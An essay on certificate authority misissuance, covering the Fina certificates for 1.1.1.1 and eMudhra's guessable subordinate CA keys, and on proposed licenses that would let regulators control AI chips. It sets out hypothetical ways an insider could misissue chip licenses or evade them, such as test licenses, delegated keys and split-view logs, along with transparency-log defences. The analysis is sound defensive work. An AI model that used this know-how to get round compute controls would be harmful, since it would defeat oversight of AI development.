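The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, a server that looks up the network address behind a website's name. Many devices send it their queries over an encrypted connection, and the resolver proves its identity with a certificate for that address. Someone with a false certificate, its private key and control of the network could pose as the resolver, read which sites a person looks up, and answer with the address of their own machine.

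Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them only in early September 2025, through a Certificate Transparency mailing list and its own vulnerability reporting program. According to the public *Incident Report*, at least one certificate also covered the names test11.hr and test12.hr, and these names suggest that somebody had filled in a test form with arbitrary values.

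Fina gave the same explanation. It told Cloudflare that it had been testing on its production systems, and that it had kept the private keys under its control and then destroyed them, according to Particle.news' *Fina CA Mis-Issued 12 TLS Certificates*. Cloudflare could not verify this, so it had to assume that somebody else might hold a key. It found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates against its users, and Fina revoked all the certificates on 4 September.

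Symantec's staff did much the same in 2015. Google spotted their google.com precertificate within about two days, while Fina's first certificate went unnoticed for about eighteen months.

Part of the reason is probably that few people were watching Fina. Microsoft's root store included it, but Apple's, Android's, Chrome's and Firefox's did not, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Fina had only about 200 unexpired certificates. But a Windows program that relies on Microsoft's root store accepts a signature from Fina just as it accepts one from an authority with millions of customers.

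The other reason was Cloudflare's own monitoring. "We failed three times," it wrote. Its alert system missed certificates for numeric addresses. Even if the alerts had worked, Cloudflare had no adequate filter for suspicious certificates, and it manages too many names for staff to review every new certificate by hand. It had also not turned the alerts on for all of its domains because they were so noisy.

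Cloudflare operates Certificate Transparency logs and offers certificate alerts to its customers, so few site owners are better placed to notice unauthorized certificates. Yet one blind spot hid all twelve certificates from it, so they were hardly twelve independent chances to notice. An insider who happened to find such a blind spot could use it repeatedly, but one who didn't know of any would still risk being caught.

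The tests also broke a rule that software could have enforced. The Baseline Requirements require an authority to validate every address it puts in a certificate, and *Incident Report* cites both that rule and Fina's own policies. Only someone with access to Cloudflare's systems could have completed a genuine check for 1.1.1.1. Fina's production system evidently signed the certificates anyway, as Symantec's had done for google.com.

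### Distrust for a poor record

Browser makers stopped trusting CNNIC, WoSign and Symantec, each after a scandal over particular certificates. More recently, Google has also removed authorities that had accumulated smaller failures and been slow to correct them.

Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, was the largest of these. In March 2024 it discovered that it had left a required link out of more than 26,000 extended validation certificates, and at first declined to revoke them. The omission didn't help anyone impersonate a website. But by then Google had followed years of incident reports from Entrust and concluded that the company was not keeping its promises to improve. Chrome and Mozilla stopped accepting its new certificates in November 2024, which Cloudflare attributed to concerns about Entrust's compliance with security standards. Entrust arranged for another authority, SSL.com,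 to supply its customers with certificates, and in 2025 it sold its public certificate business to the authority Sectigo.

On 30 May 2025, Google announced the same penalty for Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telephone company, and Netlock, a Hungarian authority. Chrome would reject certificates that they logged after 31 July. Google again cited a pattern of compliance failures and unmet commitments, but did not accuse either company of forging a certificate.

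This policy makes some sense as a defense against insiders, even though none of the three cases was about one. When Symantec had to investigate its own test certificates, it miscounted them, and Google could not rely on its answers. An authority that can't find and revoke certificates with a missing link is unlikely to do better when an employee has hidden something. Removing such an authority early also does less harm than waiting until somebody has intercepted traffic.

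There are two objections to relying on this record. It measures how well an authority handles its mistakes, so a well-organized authority with a dishonest manager would still have an excellent one. Much of it also comes from incident reports that authorities file themselves, so penalties based on it could lead them to report less. The Trustwave debate raised the same concern about punishing an authority that confesses. Google partly avoids this problem by stressing whether an authority improves, not just how many incidents it reports.

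### Why the authority can't backdate its way out

For all three authorities, Chrome used the SCTNotAfter cutoff, which goes by the logs' timestamps (SCTs) and not by the date the authority writes in the certificate. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the times in a certificate's valid SCTs and $T$ is the cutoff, Chrome accepts the certificate only if

$$\min(t_1, \dots, t_n) \le T.$$

A certificate that the logs first received in September therefore fails a cutoff of 31 July, even if the authority dated it 10 July.

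Because the rule uses the earliest timestamp, one log operator could defeat it by writing a false time, but would risk being caught. If the operator added the entry in September with a July timestamp, anyone following the log would see that it was more than a month late. If the operator left the entry out, the SCT inside the certificate would prove that the operator had broken its promise to log the certificate, provided that somebody obtained the certificate and checked.

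An authority could also log precertificates before the deadline and sign the final certificates afterwards. It would have to name each site and public key publicly in advance, and under today's rules the certificates could last no more than 200 days. The method might therefore help a company keep selling for a few more weeks, but it offers little to an attacker who wants to go unseen.

A timestamp cutoff spares existing customers, which makes it easier for a browser maker to act early. But it does not protect against a bad certificate that the authority logged before the cutoff, so the browser maker still has to block that certificate separately.

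### What became of Trustwave, CNNIC and MCS

Browsers continued to trust Trustwave's root certificates after it sold an interception certificate, but the company later chose to leave the certificate business. In 2021 it sold SecureTrust, the division that ran its certificate authority, to a payment security company now called VikingCloud. LevelBlue's purchase of Trustwave in 2025 therefore did not include the certificate business.

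CNNIC does not seem to have regained the trust of the major browsers. Mozilla deleted CNNIC's two roots in 2017, once the list of CNNIC's old certificates was no longer needed. There is no public sign that MCS Holdings, the Egyptian company that put CNNIC's test certificate in a firewall, ever received another subordinate CA certificate.

### eMudhra: eight private keys that anyone could work out

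The fastest response so far followed a different kind of failure. eMudhra, an identity company in Bengaluru, applied for a place in Mozilla's root store in 2018. It cited its work for India's tax authorities and army, according to MK's *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm*, and became one of roughly a hundred organizations that all the main browsers trusted. In October 2026, a researcher found that anyone could work out the private keys of eight of its subordinate CAs.

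The faulty keys were elliptic-curve keys. For a key of this kind, the private key is a whole number $d$, and the public key is a point $Q$ on a curve, calculated by adding a fixed starting point $G$ to itself $d$ times:

$$Q = dG.$$

$G$ is public, and the certificate contains $Q$. Calculating $Q$ from $d$ is quick, but for a large random $d$ nobody has a practical way to recover $d$ from $Q$. The private number $d$ normally has hundreds of bits of entropy, a measure of randomness in which each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely values. According to *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites* (Geller, 2026), eMudhra's had between three and eight bits. Eight bits allow only $2^8 = 256$ values, so an attacker could calculate $G$, $2G$, $3G$ and so on until a point matched $Q$. An ordinary laptop could do this in a fraction of a second.

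The researcher, who goes by Wayne, proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here" with all eight keys. Anyone could check the signatures against the public keys in eMudhra's certificates. The eight were not limited to particular domains, and six of them could sign certificates for websites, so whoever worked out those keys could impersonate any site to software that still accepted them. (The other two were for signing programs.)

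eMudhra blamed the faulty key generation on an error in its own scripts, and there is no evidence that anyone there weakened the keys on purpose or misused them. But an employee who wanted to give an accomplice a CA's power could sabotage key generation in the same way. The accomplice would need only the public certificate, and the sabotage would look like a bug.

The hardware security module that was supposed to protect the keys did not help, because such a module can stop people from copying a key out but not from guessing a number below 256. eMudhra created the keys on 30 April 2025 at a key ceremony, a formal session for generating keys. According to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), eMudhra later acknowledged that the private keys had passed through the memory of a Python program on an ordinary computer before they were loaded into the module.

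The certificates were public for about eighteen months before anyone noticed the problem, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. The tools that authorities and browser makers commonly used did not check for private keys that were too small. Within an hour of the report, Chrome's team ran a Google program called paranoid_crypto over every CA certificate that Chrome trusted and found no other weak keys of known types, according to *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026). The test was quick and available, but nobody had been running it routinely. Chrome has since proposed requiring authorities to pass such a test before they disclose a new CA certificate.

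eMudhra's subordinate CAs had other problems that spring. In *eMudhra*, a ticket on Mozilla's bug tracker, naveen.ml reported for the company that it had disclosed a subordinate certificate two days late. It had generated the certificate on 30 April, the day of the ceremony. On 29 May, staff made revocation lists for six subordinate CAs by hand and signed them with the wrong private keys, so nobody could verify the lists. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra*, the ticket for the weak keys, links to that incident. The six may have been the six weak website CAs, but the link doesn't prove it. If they were, a closer look at the keys could have exposed the fault more than sixteen months earlier. Mozilla Bugzilla records that eMudhra attributed the error to an incorrect setting and insufficient checks.

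### From hours to weeks: who blocked the keys, and when

Wayne reported the keys on Saturday, 17 October. Chrome's team received the report at 18:05 UTC, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Mozilla received a report at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, less than three hours later, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. In 2012, Mozilla needed a software release to block Trustwave's two certificates.

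| Software | Block took effect | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 17 October | Block list, without a browser update |
| Firefox | 17 October | Block list, without a browser update |
| Safari, Mail and other software using Apple's security frameworks | From 19 October | Configuration data sent to devices |
| Microsoft's platforms | 20 October | Windows list of disallowed certificates |
| Programs written in Go | From 20 October | New release with a built-in block list |
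| Command-line tools in macOS | 9 November | Operating system update |

The dates for the browser makers come from *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site that explained the incident and let people test their own software. eMudhra revoked the certificates on 18 October and told the press that it had done so within 14 hours of discovery, so Chrome and Firefox users were protected before its own revocation could have reached them.

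Each of the six website CAs had two certificates. One led to eMudhra's own G3 root, and the other, which Sectigo had signed, led to a much older root. Google blocked each CA's public key, so its block covered both certificates. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* lists all twelve certificates individually.

Certificate Transparency had probably protected people during the eighteen months before that. A forged certificate needed SCTs to work in Chrome, Edge, Safari or (from 2025) Firefox, and the logs contained no entries from these subordinate CAs, so it seems nobody used the keys against those browsers. But most other software doesn't require SCTs, and nobody knows whether an attacker used the keys against that software.

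Much of that software also had no block list. Programs written in the Go language often check certificates themselves, and Go had to add a block list in an urgent release (Checkmarx, *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk*, 2026). Linux distributions, Node.js and the Python package certifi also shipped updates. For software that uses Mozilla's list of roots but not its block list, Mozilla removed the G3 root altogether. Jackson warned that users of that software would be unable to reach some servers until those servers changed certificates.

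On Macs, Safari was safe from 19 October, but the built-in versions of curl, git and Python checked certificates against a separate file and ignored both Apple's block and revocation. Someone who controlled the network could have made git download malicious code, or stolen the passwords that developers use for GitHub. Apple told administrators they could delete the G3 root from the file, but the tools would still accept the copies signed by Sectigo. Blocking those too meant deleting the older root, which could break unrelated websites. macOS 27.2, released on 26 October, did not fix the problem and undid the deletions. The fix came on 9 November, 23 days after the report.

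So the response was excellent where one company controlled the software, had a list ready and could update it remotely. Elsewhere it depended on dozens of separate maintainers releasing updates and on every user installing them.

### How eMudhra lost its place

On 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website certificate business. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* (2026) reported that the company's shares fell 20% that day and that it denied any breach of its infrastructure. The business brought in about 1% of eMudhra's revenue. The chairman, V. Srinivasan, said eMudhra had handled the incident diligently, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026).

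The browser makers were more critical. On 20 October, Mozilla had sent eMudhra a list of questions and asked for a first reply within 24 hours. Three days later, it had received none. eMudhra blamed the delay on attention from social media, investors and customers, which Chrome's team said was not an acceptable reason. eMudhra then argued that the rules gave it 14 days to file a full report, but it did not file one until 10 November, more than a week after that deadline.

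By then the problem had grown to include the other eight of the sixteen keys eMudhra had made at the April 2025 ceremony. These used the older RSA method and had passed through the same Python program. They were not weak, but anyone with sufficient access to that computer might have copied them, though there is no evidence that anyone did. eMudhra could not show that its handling of the keys had met its own published rules. It revoked the eight certificates on 7 November and gave the reason as "cessation of operation". A commenter asked why it had not chosen "key compromise", and as of 14 November eMudhra had not answered.

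Chrome removed the G3 root in late October, about ten days after the report. That left eMudhra's G1 root, which had no known weak keys beneath it. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would reject any certificate under G1 whose earliest log timestamp was after 16 November 2026. It explained that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the weak keys already found. Mozilla's code set the same deadline, and Microsoft scheduled the removal of four eMudhra roots from Edge for that day.

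This reverses the burden of proof in the Symantec dispute. Symantec argued in 2017 that nobody had shown that most of its partners' certificates were faulty, and it kept issuing from its old systems for most of that year. With eMudhra, Chrome's team considered the lack of a satisfactory explanation enough reason to act. Acting was easier because eMudhra was already leaving and had far fewer customers to disrupt.

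About 30,800 certificates under G3 belonged to a single group of customers in the United States, and eMudhra moved them to G1. The group was probably InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities. In November, InCommon told its members that G1 was no longer viable either, and that they had to replace the affected certificates with ones from SSL.com by the end of 16 November. Firefox users also reported that two Indian government websites no longer loaded, and Mozilla traced both problems to the eMudhra incident.

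### What causes misissuance, and who finds it

Most recorded failures at certificate authorities are more mundane than these. In *A Complete Study of P.K.I.*, Serrano, Hadan and Camp (2019) collected more than 1,300 incidents and examined 379 in detail. Software bugs caused about a quarter, authorities misreading or not knowing the rules caused about 18%, and human error caused about 10%.

Deliberate conduct appears mainly in a category that makes up about 14% of the sample. The category combines business models, decisions by the authority and testing, so it would cover both Trustwave's sale and Symantec's test certificates. Its share is therefore a rough upper limit on deliberate misuse in the public record, but a poor estimate of how many employees or managers meant to deceive anyone. An investigator who finds a missing domain check often can't tell whether somebody forgot it or skipped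 it on purpose, and an insider would naturally claim to have forgotten it. The sample also omits incidents that nobody discovered.

Authorities report many of their own technical lapses, as eMudhra did when it was two days late with a disclosure. Their record is much worse in serious cases. Trustwave announced its own sale, but Google found the certificates from TurkTrust, ANSSI and CNNIC, as well as Symantec's google.com test. Outsiders also exposed WoSign, CrossCert, Fina and eMudhra. That makes eight of nine cases exposed by outsiders, though these cases may have become famous partly because the authority missed them or kept quiet.

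Fina seems to be the only publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an authority's own staff issued certificates for somebody else's address. There is no known case from those years of managers selling the power to intercept traffic, as Trustwave did. Logging has probably made such a sale much less attractive. But Fina's tests went unnoticed for eighteen months, so other cases may also have gone unnoticed.

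## AI chip licenses: how they would be signed and how an insider could misissue one

Under several proposals, an AI chip would check a license much as a browser checks a certificate. The license would be a small signed message that lets the chip do a set amount of computing. Once the chip had used up that amount, it would stop or slow down until its owner supplied a new license. The organization that held the signing key would decide which chips kept running, and an insider could sign licenses that broke the rules.

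The main purpose of an AI chip license is to make smuggled and stolen chips useless. The United States requires an export license to ship advanced chips to many places, but that is a legal document and has no effect on a chip already smuggled abroad. In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested in a report for the Washington think tank CNAS that exported chips should also need an operating license, linked to the terms of their export license. Early versions could be added by updating the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed much the same thing that month. Both reports surveyed many mechanisms, so neither covered this one in much detail. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version in enough detail to show where an insider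 could interfere.

### From request to expiry

A license in Petrie's design is a small file that names one chip, carries a license number, and states how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run. Petrie's example allows $10^{15}$ cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

1. The owner collects the ID numbers of its chips and sends them to a regulator, through a web portal or even by email. The regulator may also ask where the chips are and what they are for.
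2. If the regulator approves, it writes licenses for each chip and signs them with its private key.
3. The owner loads a license onto the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the chipmaker's signature. The firmware contains the regulator's public key.
4. The firmware uses that key to check the signature on the license. It also checks that the license names this chip, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the license number is higher than any the chip has used before.
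5. The chip permanently records the license number, so that nobody can use the license on it twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license, and if it finds none, it does no more computing until it gets one.

If the chip loses power, it also loses the rest of its allowance. Other versions are less strict when a license expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licenses to temporary passwords and would let a chip with an expired license keep running at reduced capacity.

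Step 5 needs memory that the owner can't rewrite. Chips have some in the form of one-way fuses, but Petrie thought there might be only tens or hundreds to spare, so each license would have to last a long time. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number whenever it needs permission, and the regulator could sign a reply that is valid only for that number.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a stronger design based on this random number, or nonce. The design puts thousands of small circuits throughout the chip, each of which generates its own nonce, checks its own license and controls some simple but essential function, such as routing data. Each circuit's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the logic beside them. Ten thousand of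 the circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

Both designs rely on expiry because, as Petrie points out, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection, so nobody could reliably revoke a misissued license either. Firefox blocked eMudhra's certificates within three hours of Mozilla receiving the report, but a chip with a misissued license would keep running until the allowance ran out.

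The 2025 design would also need many signatures. Petrie assumed a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and two licenses per circuit per day, to show that two nonces would almost never match. At that rate, software would have to sign two billion licenses a day, as it does most web certificates, so an insider would probably tamper with the list of approved chips rather than the signing itself.

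### What exists in December 2026

No AI chip on the market is known to require a license of this kind. Chip licensing is still a proposal more than two years after Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within 12 months in the best case and a more secure hardware version in two to four years. Nvidia's public documents implied that the H100 already had the most important security features.

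The closest thing to a prototype is a November 2023 demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security. According to Wired (2024), it showed how the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. It controlled access to a model, not the operation of an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss a more ambitious idea, a processor attached to each AI chip that could make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more cautious about building such checks into chips. It warns of unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers, and notes that insecure chips might need to be replaced.

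Location checking, by contrast, is already in use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of their chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips and had been largely optional, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia did not say that it could switch a chip off.

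Congress has also focused on verifying where chips are. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wanted from the start to prevent unlicensed chips from booting as well, but Reuters reported in 2025 that this would be technically more complex than verifying location. Foster explained in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, that the resulting Chip Security Act would only require a study of time-limited licenses. In a letter published by Senator Cotton's office, the bill's sponsors described it as requiring location verification. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 may not require even that. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) found that the Commerce Department could choose periodic on-site audits instead.

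The committee's version allows two years to study further mechanisms, and then up to two more for Commerce to require any it considers appropriate. If Congress passes the bill this month as part of the annual defense act, a licensing requirement under it might not arrive until late 2030, if at all. Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately called the existing bill's tracking measures feasible, while the industry's trade association publicly described them as "potentially infeasible", but neither statement was about licenses.

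### Who would sign

Petrie left open which organization should approve licenses but thought it probably shouldn't be the chipmaker, which might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. The chipmaker could still deliver licenses that a regulator had signed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips instead get periodic authorization from the "compute provider", a term that suggests a company.

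Foster wants a group of allied governments to share the power, partly because other countries would not accept an American president deciding alone whose chips may run. In Foster's example, six countries each hold part of the key, and any four can issue a license. If any $k$ of $n$ parties can sign, misissuing a license takes $k$ dishonest parties, and blocking one takes $n - k + 1$. With four of six, a single corrupt official can neither misissue a license nor block one, but three governments acting together could shut down everyone's chips.

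This rule is stronger than any the web has for ordinary certificates, which one authority can sign alone. But it works only if the governments check applications separately. If five of them automatically sign whatever appears in the sixth's database, whoever edits that database can get a license for any chip. Symantec also had a separate team to approve requests, and that team approved an unauthorized certificate for google.com. With billions of signatures to issue each day, governments would be under pressure to rely on one shared list.

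In a firmware-based design, the chipmaker has a great deal of power even if it never signs a license, because its key signs the firmware that contains the license check and the regulator's public key. Petrie warned that someone could steal the chipmaker's key, or get an employee to add a backdoor or produce a modified version of the firmware. Chips running that version might never need a license again, which would be worse than any one misissued license. So even if only a government signed licenses, the system would depend on employees at both the government and the chipmaker.

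The 2025 design reduces this risk by building the issuer's public key into the circuit, where no firmware update can change it. This requires more trust in the people who design and manufacture the chip. Petrie proposes checking their work by auditing the design and by taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. A built-in key also can't be replaced if the matching private key leaks, which is a good reason to follow Petrie's suggestion of using different keys for different batches of chips.

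The proposals cover insiders at the issuer less fully. Petrie's 2024 paper discusses a leak of the regulator's private key, and the 2025 paper discusses its theft. Both recommend that several parties sign jointly, and the later one also recommends hardware security modules and physical access controls. Neither separately discusses an official who is authorized to use the key and approves the wrong chip, and the 2025 paper excludes how to make such decisions from its scope. Joint signing would hinder such an official, but a hardware security module would not.

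Nobody has issued chip licenses yet, so the three cases below are hypothetical. They adapt web incidents to Petrie's designs and do not come from the proposals themselves.

### An engineer's test license that works on any chip

Suppose an engineer at the regulator tests new firmware on dozens of laboratory chips each day and is tired of making a separate license for each. The chipmaker helps by adding to the firmware an all-zero ID that every chip accepts as its own. The engineer signs one license for that ID, using the real key because the chips accept no other. Symantec's staff issued unauthorized certificates in a similar way, by running tests on the systems that signed real ones.

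Petrie's firmware would reject this license, because the ID in a license has to match the chip's. The mistake therefore requires a lapse at two organizations. But it is easy to add a shortcut for testing and forget to remove it, and Foster noticed that Nvidia's public documents seemed to mention a debug mode that bypasses the check on firmware.

If the test license then left the laboratory on a contractor's laptop, it would be more dangerous than Symantec's precertificate for google.com, which covered one company's site for one day. Unlike a certificate, the license would work without a private key, so anyone who had the file could copy it to any number of chips.

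Each chip would accept the license only once, because the license number would be recorded. But one use could be enough if the engineer had entered a huge allowance to avoid interruptions. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, $10^{20}$ cycles would last more than 1,800 years, so in practice the chip would run until it next lost power. Petrie says the firmware should check that the allowance is reasonable, but the only example given is that it shouldn't be negative. A strict upper limit would take almost no effort to add and would greatly reduce the damage.

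Under the 2025 design, the leaked file would be useless because every circuit generates a new nonce. The equivalent mistake would be a test server that signs any nonce it receives. The server would do just as much harm while it ran, but somebody could turn it off, and the chips would then stop when their current allowances ran out.

### A license key for a large customer

Now suppose a company trains models in a data center that it keeps disconnected from the internet for security. It has to carry nonces out and licenses in, and a delay could halt tens of thousands of chips during a training run. Petrie recognized that sending nonces out of such a site might raise concerns about leaking data. The company asks to sign its own licenses and offers to keep the key in a hardware module, allow an inspection, and promise in a contract to license only its own chips, and only for approved work. The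 regulator's managers agree.

Trustwave's sale had the same safeguards, but the customer could still sign certificates for any website. Similarly, the license-signing module would sign licenses for forbidden work as well as permitted work.

A technical limit would be more practical than it was for Trustwave. With separate keys for each batch of chips, the regulator could give the company a key that works only on the batch it bought. The company could run its data center but couldn't use the key on a smuggled chip from another batch.

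A key limited to one honest company's chips does little harm if the licenses are only meant to stop smuggling. But Foster also wants licenses to give governments regular leverage over what the largest companies do, since an owner that refused to report on its work would have to explain itself at the next renewal. A company with its own key would never have to renew. If governments ordered a halt to some kind of training, the company could continue it on its own chips despite the limit on the key.

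(Petrie's designs have no equivalent of a subordinate CA certificate, so the regulator would have to share its own key for that batch or have the chips accept a second one. The extra work might make managers think twice. It might also lead chipmakers to add a convenient way to delegate, as the web did.)

### A reseller's key on the wrong machine

In the last case, a reseller in a third country installs chips for small customers, and the regulator gives it a signing key for a two-week trial. The contract allows the reseller to license only chips on an approved list. The reseller puts the key on what it considers its most secure machine, a server that manages its customers' chips remotely. That server automatically renews any license that expires, whether or not the chip is on the list. Some customers have sold their chips to buyers across the border. Those chips are still connected to the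 server, so it renews their licenses too.

In this scenario, nobody at the reseller meant to help smugglers. MCS likewise said it hadn't meant to intercept anyone's traffic when it stored CNNIC's test key on a firewall. The regulator would find it no easier than CNNIC did to learn where the key was.

The 2025 design wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Its main version stores no secrets in the chip's circuits, so an attacker has nothing to extract. But a nonce alone doesn't prove which chip generated it, so the server would need another way to distinguish approved chips from smuggled ones. Foster's location checks use a secret number inside each chip to prove its identity, and the server could use the same number.

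The trial might also be hard to end. Any browser could compare the end date of MCS's certificate with a clock, but Petrie's 2024 design counts cycles and doesn't check dates. Chips would therefore keep accepting the reseller's key after the two weeks until new firmware removed it. The reseller's customers could also store licenses signed during the trial and use them much later. Petrie anticipated this stockpiling and suggested that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more, but here the reseller would issue them. Foster's version could handle an end date much better, because the chip compares a six-month license with a trusted timer when it boots.

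### The missing victim

Chrome probably exposed MCS's firewall, but nothing similar would happen at the reseller, where the customers would see only that their chips worked.

A false certificate deceives a website's visitors and misuses the site owner's name. Both have reasons to object, and the owner of a large site may have staff looking for such certificates. When a chip accepts a false license, no person is deceived, and the license's holder has every reason to keep quiet because it gets the computing power it wanted. The people who might be harmed, for example by a dangerous model trained on smuggled chips, have no contact with the chip and no way of knowing the license exists.

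The closest web counterpart to a misissued chip license is probably the certificate that StartCom apparently backdated for Tyro, because no other website's owner had grounds to complain about it. Investigators found it only because they were already looking into WoSign.

Some misissued licenses would have a victim who could alert the issuer. The owner of stolen chips would report the theft, and the issuer could then watch for license requests naming those chips. In Petrie's 2024 design, a false license with a very high number would also make the chip reject later genuine licenses with lower numbers. An honest owner would soon complain, but a smuggler with no genuine licenses would lose nothing.

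If the issuer wrongly refused a license, the owner would complain at once because expensive chips would be sitting idle. The issuer would therefore hear about most of its wrongful refusals but very few of its wrongful approvals, and its staff would learn to approve doubtful cases. Petrie raised a similar concern about chipmakers, but a regulator would get the same complaints.

Misissuing licenses would be harder than misissuing certificates in one respect. A single certificate for google.com can do serious damage in an afternoon, but a single chip can't do much. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and a large training run can last for months. If licenses lasted half a day, an insider keeping 10,000 chips running for 90 days would have to renew every chip's license 180 times, and a colleague might notice at any point. With Foster's six-month licenses, the insider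 would have to license each chip only once.

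## What detection and punishment would look like for chip licenses

Certificate Transparency constrains insiders because browsers enforce it. Someone who signs an unauthorized certificate has to publish it, or Chrome will reject it. A chip could similarly refuse to run unless its license came with proof of being in a public log. Petrie's designs do not include such a log, but engineers have already built most of the parts for other purposes.

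### A license that carries its own proof

1. The issuer signs a license and submits it to the log, which adds it to a Merkle tree, the structure that reduces a whole record to one short hash.
2. The log signs the new tree head. Several independent organizations, called cosigners, check that the new tree still contains everything in the old one, then add their own signatures.
3. The owner receives a bundle containing the license, its position in the log, the hashes that connect it to the root, and the signed tree head.
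4. The chip checks the issuer's signature on the license and recomputes the root from the license and the hashes. It compares the result with the tree head and counts the valid signatures from cosigners on its built-in list.

For a log of ten million licenses, the proof needs $\lceil \log_2 10^7 \rceil = 24$ hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes. Signatures from the log and three cosigners would add about 64 bytes each under a common scheme, so the bundle would be little more than a kilobyte. An owner could carry it into a disconnected data center on a drive, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing with the licenses.

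Petrie's 2025 design involves two billion licenses a day, so after a year the log would hold 730 billion entries. That would make the log unwieldy, but the proofs would still be small, at about 40 hashes each. The issuer could shrink the log a thousandfold by gathering the licenses for a chip's thousand circuits into a small tree and logging only its root. Each circuit would still have to hash the proof and check several signatures instead of one. Petrie budgets 40,000 transistors per circuit, mostly for checking a signature, so the circuits would probably have to grow somewhat.

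Chrome accepts a certificate if a log's operator has promised to add it to the log soon, and somebody may later catch the operator breaking that promise. This would work poorly for chips, because a smuggler has no reason to show anyone the promise. The chip should therefore require proof that the license is already in the log.

### What an offline chip can and cannot check

A chip can check the bundle offline. Sigsum (2022), a project that builds logs for signed software, designed its proofs so that users can verify them even if the log is unreachable. It contrasted this with Rekor, another software log, whose users at the time had to query the log or rely on a promise.

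The chip can't tell whether anyone at the issuer properly approved the license, or whether the issuer has since cancelled it. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, acknowledges a similar limit in a directory of encryption keys, where the proof shows that a key is in the log but not that it is the newest entry for that person.

Finally, a chip without a trusted clock can't tell how old a tree head is. Cosigners put the time in their signatures, and Valsorda uses those times to detect a log that is serving an old copy, but the chip has no current time to compare them with. The chip can still check that the tree head is recent if the license must contain a random number the chip has just generated, as in Petrie's 2025 design, because no log could have recorded that license earlier.

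The cosigners are meant to prevent a split view. Suppose an insider controls both the issuer's key and the log's key, and puts licenses for 10,000 smuggled chips in a second tree that the public never sees. The smuggler controls every message that reaches the chips, so the chips can't compare tree heads with anyone. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposed cosigning for a very similar situation, in which an attacker can block a client's communications.

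An honest cosigner keeps the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof, which shows that the new tree extends the old one. The smuggler's tree does not extend the public tree, so no such proof exists and the cosigner refuses to sign the smuggler's tree head.

How many cosigners the chip should require takes some care. Let there be $n$ cosigners, of which the chip requires $k$ signatures and the people reading the log require $m$. The two groups must share at least

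$$k + m - n$$

members, and an insider needs all the shared ones to sign both trees. Valsorda gives the example of ten cosigners and a client that requires three. Readers then need signatures from eight, and even so the overlap is only one. If chips and readers each required seven, the insider would have to corrupt four. The price is that if any four cosigners went offline, lawful owners could get no new licenses either.

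Even a perfect set of cosigners would approve a log full of smugglers' licenses, as long as nobody had deleted anything. Cosigners don't examine what the entries contain, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses, so somebody else has to.

### Who would read the log?

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* says that a log is only useful for forensics if nobody checks its entries until after the damage is done. A website's owner has a reason to check the log for certificates misissued for their site, but the holder of a misissued chip license would rather nobody found it.

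The chipmaker could monitor the licenses. It knows which chip IDs it has issued and whom it sold the chips to, so it could spot a license for a chip that doesn't exist or has been reported stolen. Export officials could also monitor them, since they know where chips are supposed to be. But if one of those officials is the insider, the monitor has to work outside their office, perhaps in an inspector general's department. In Foster's scheme of six governments, the other five could each run a monitor.

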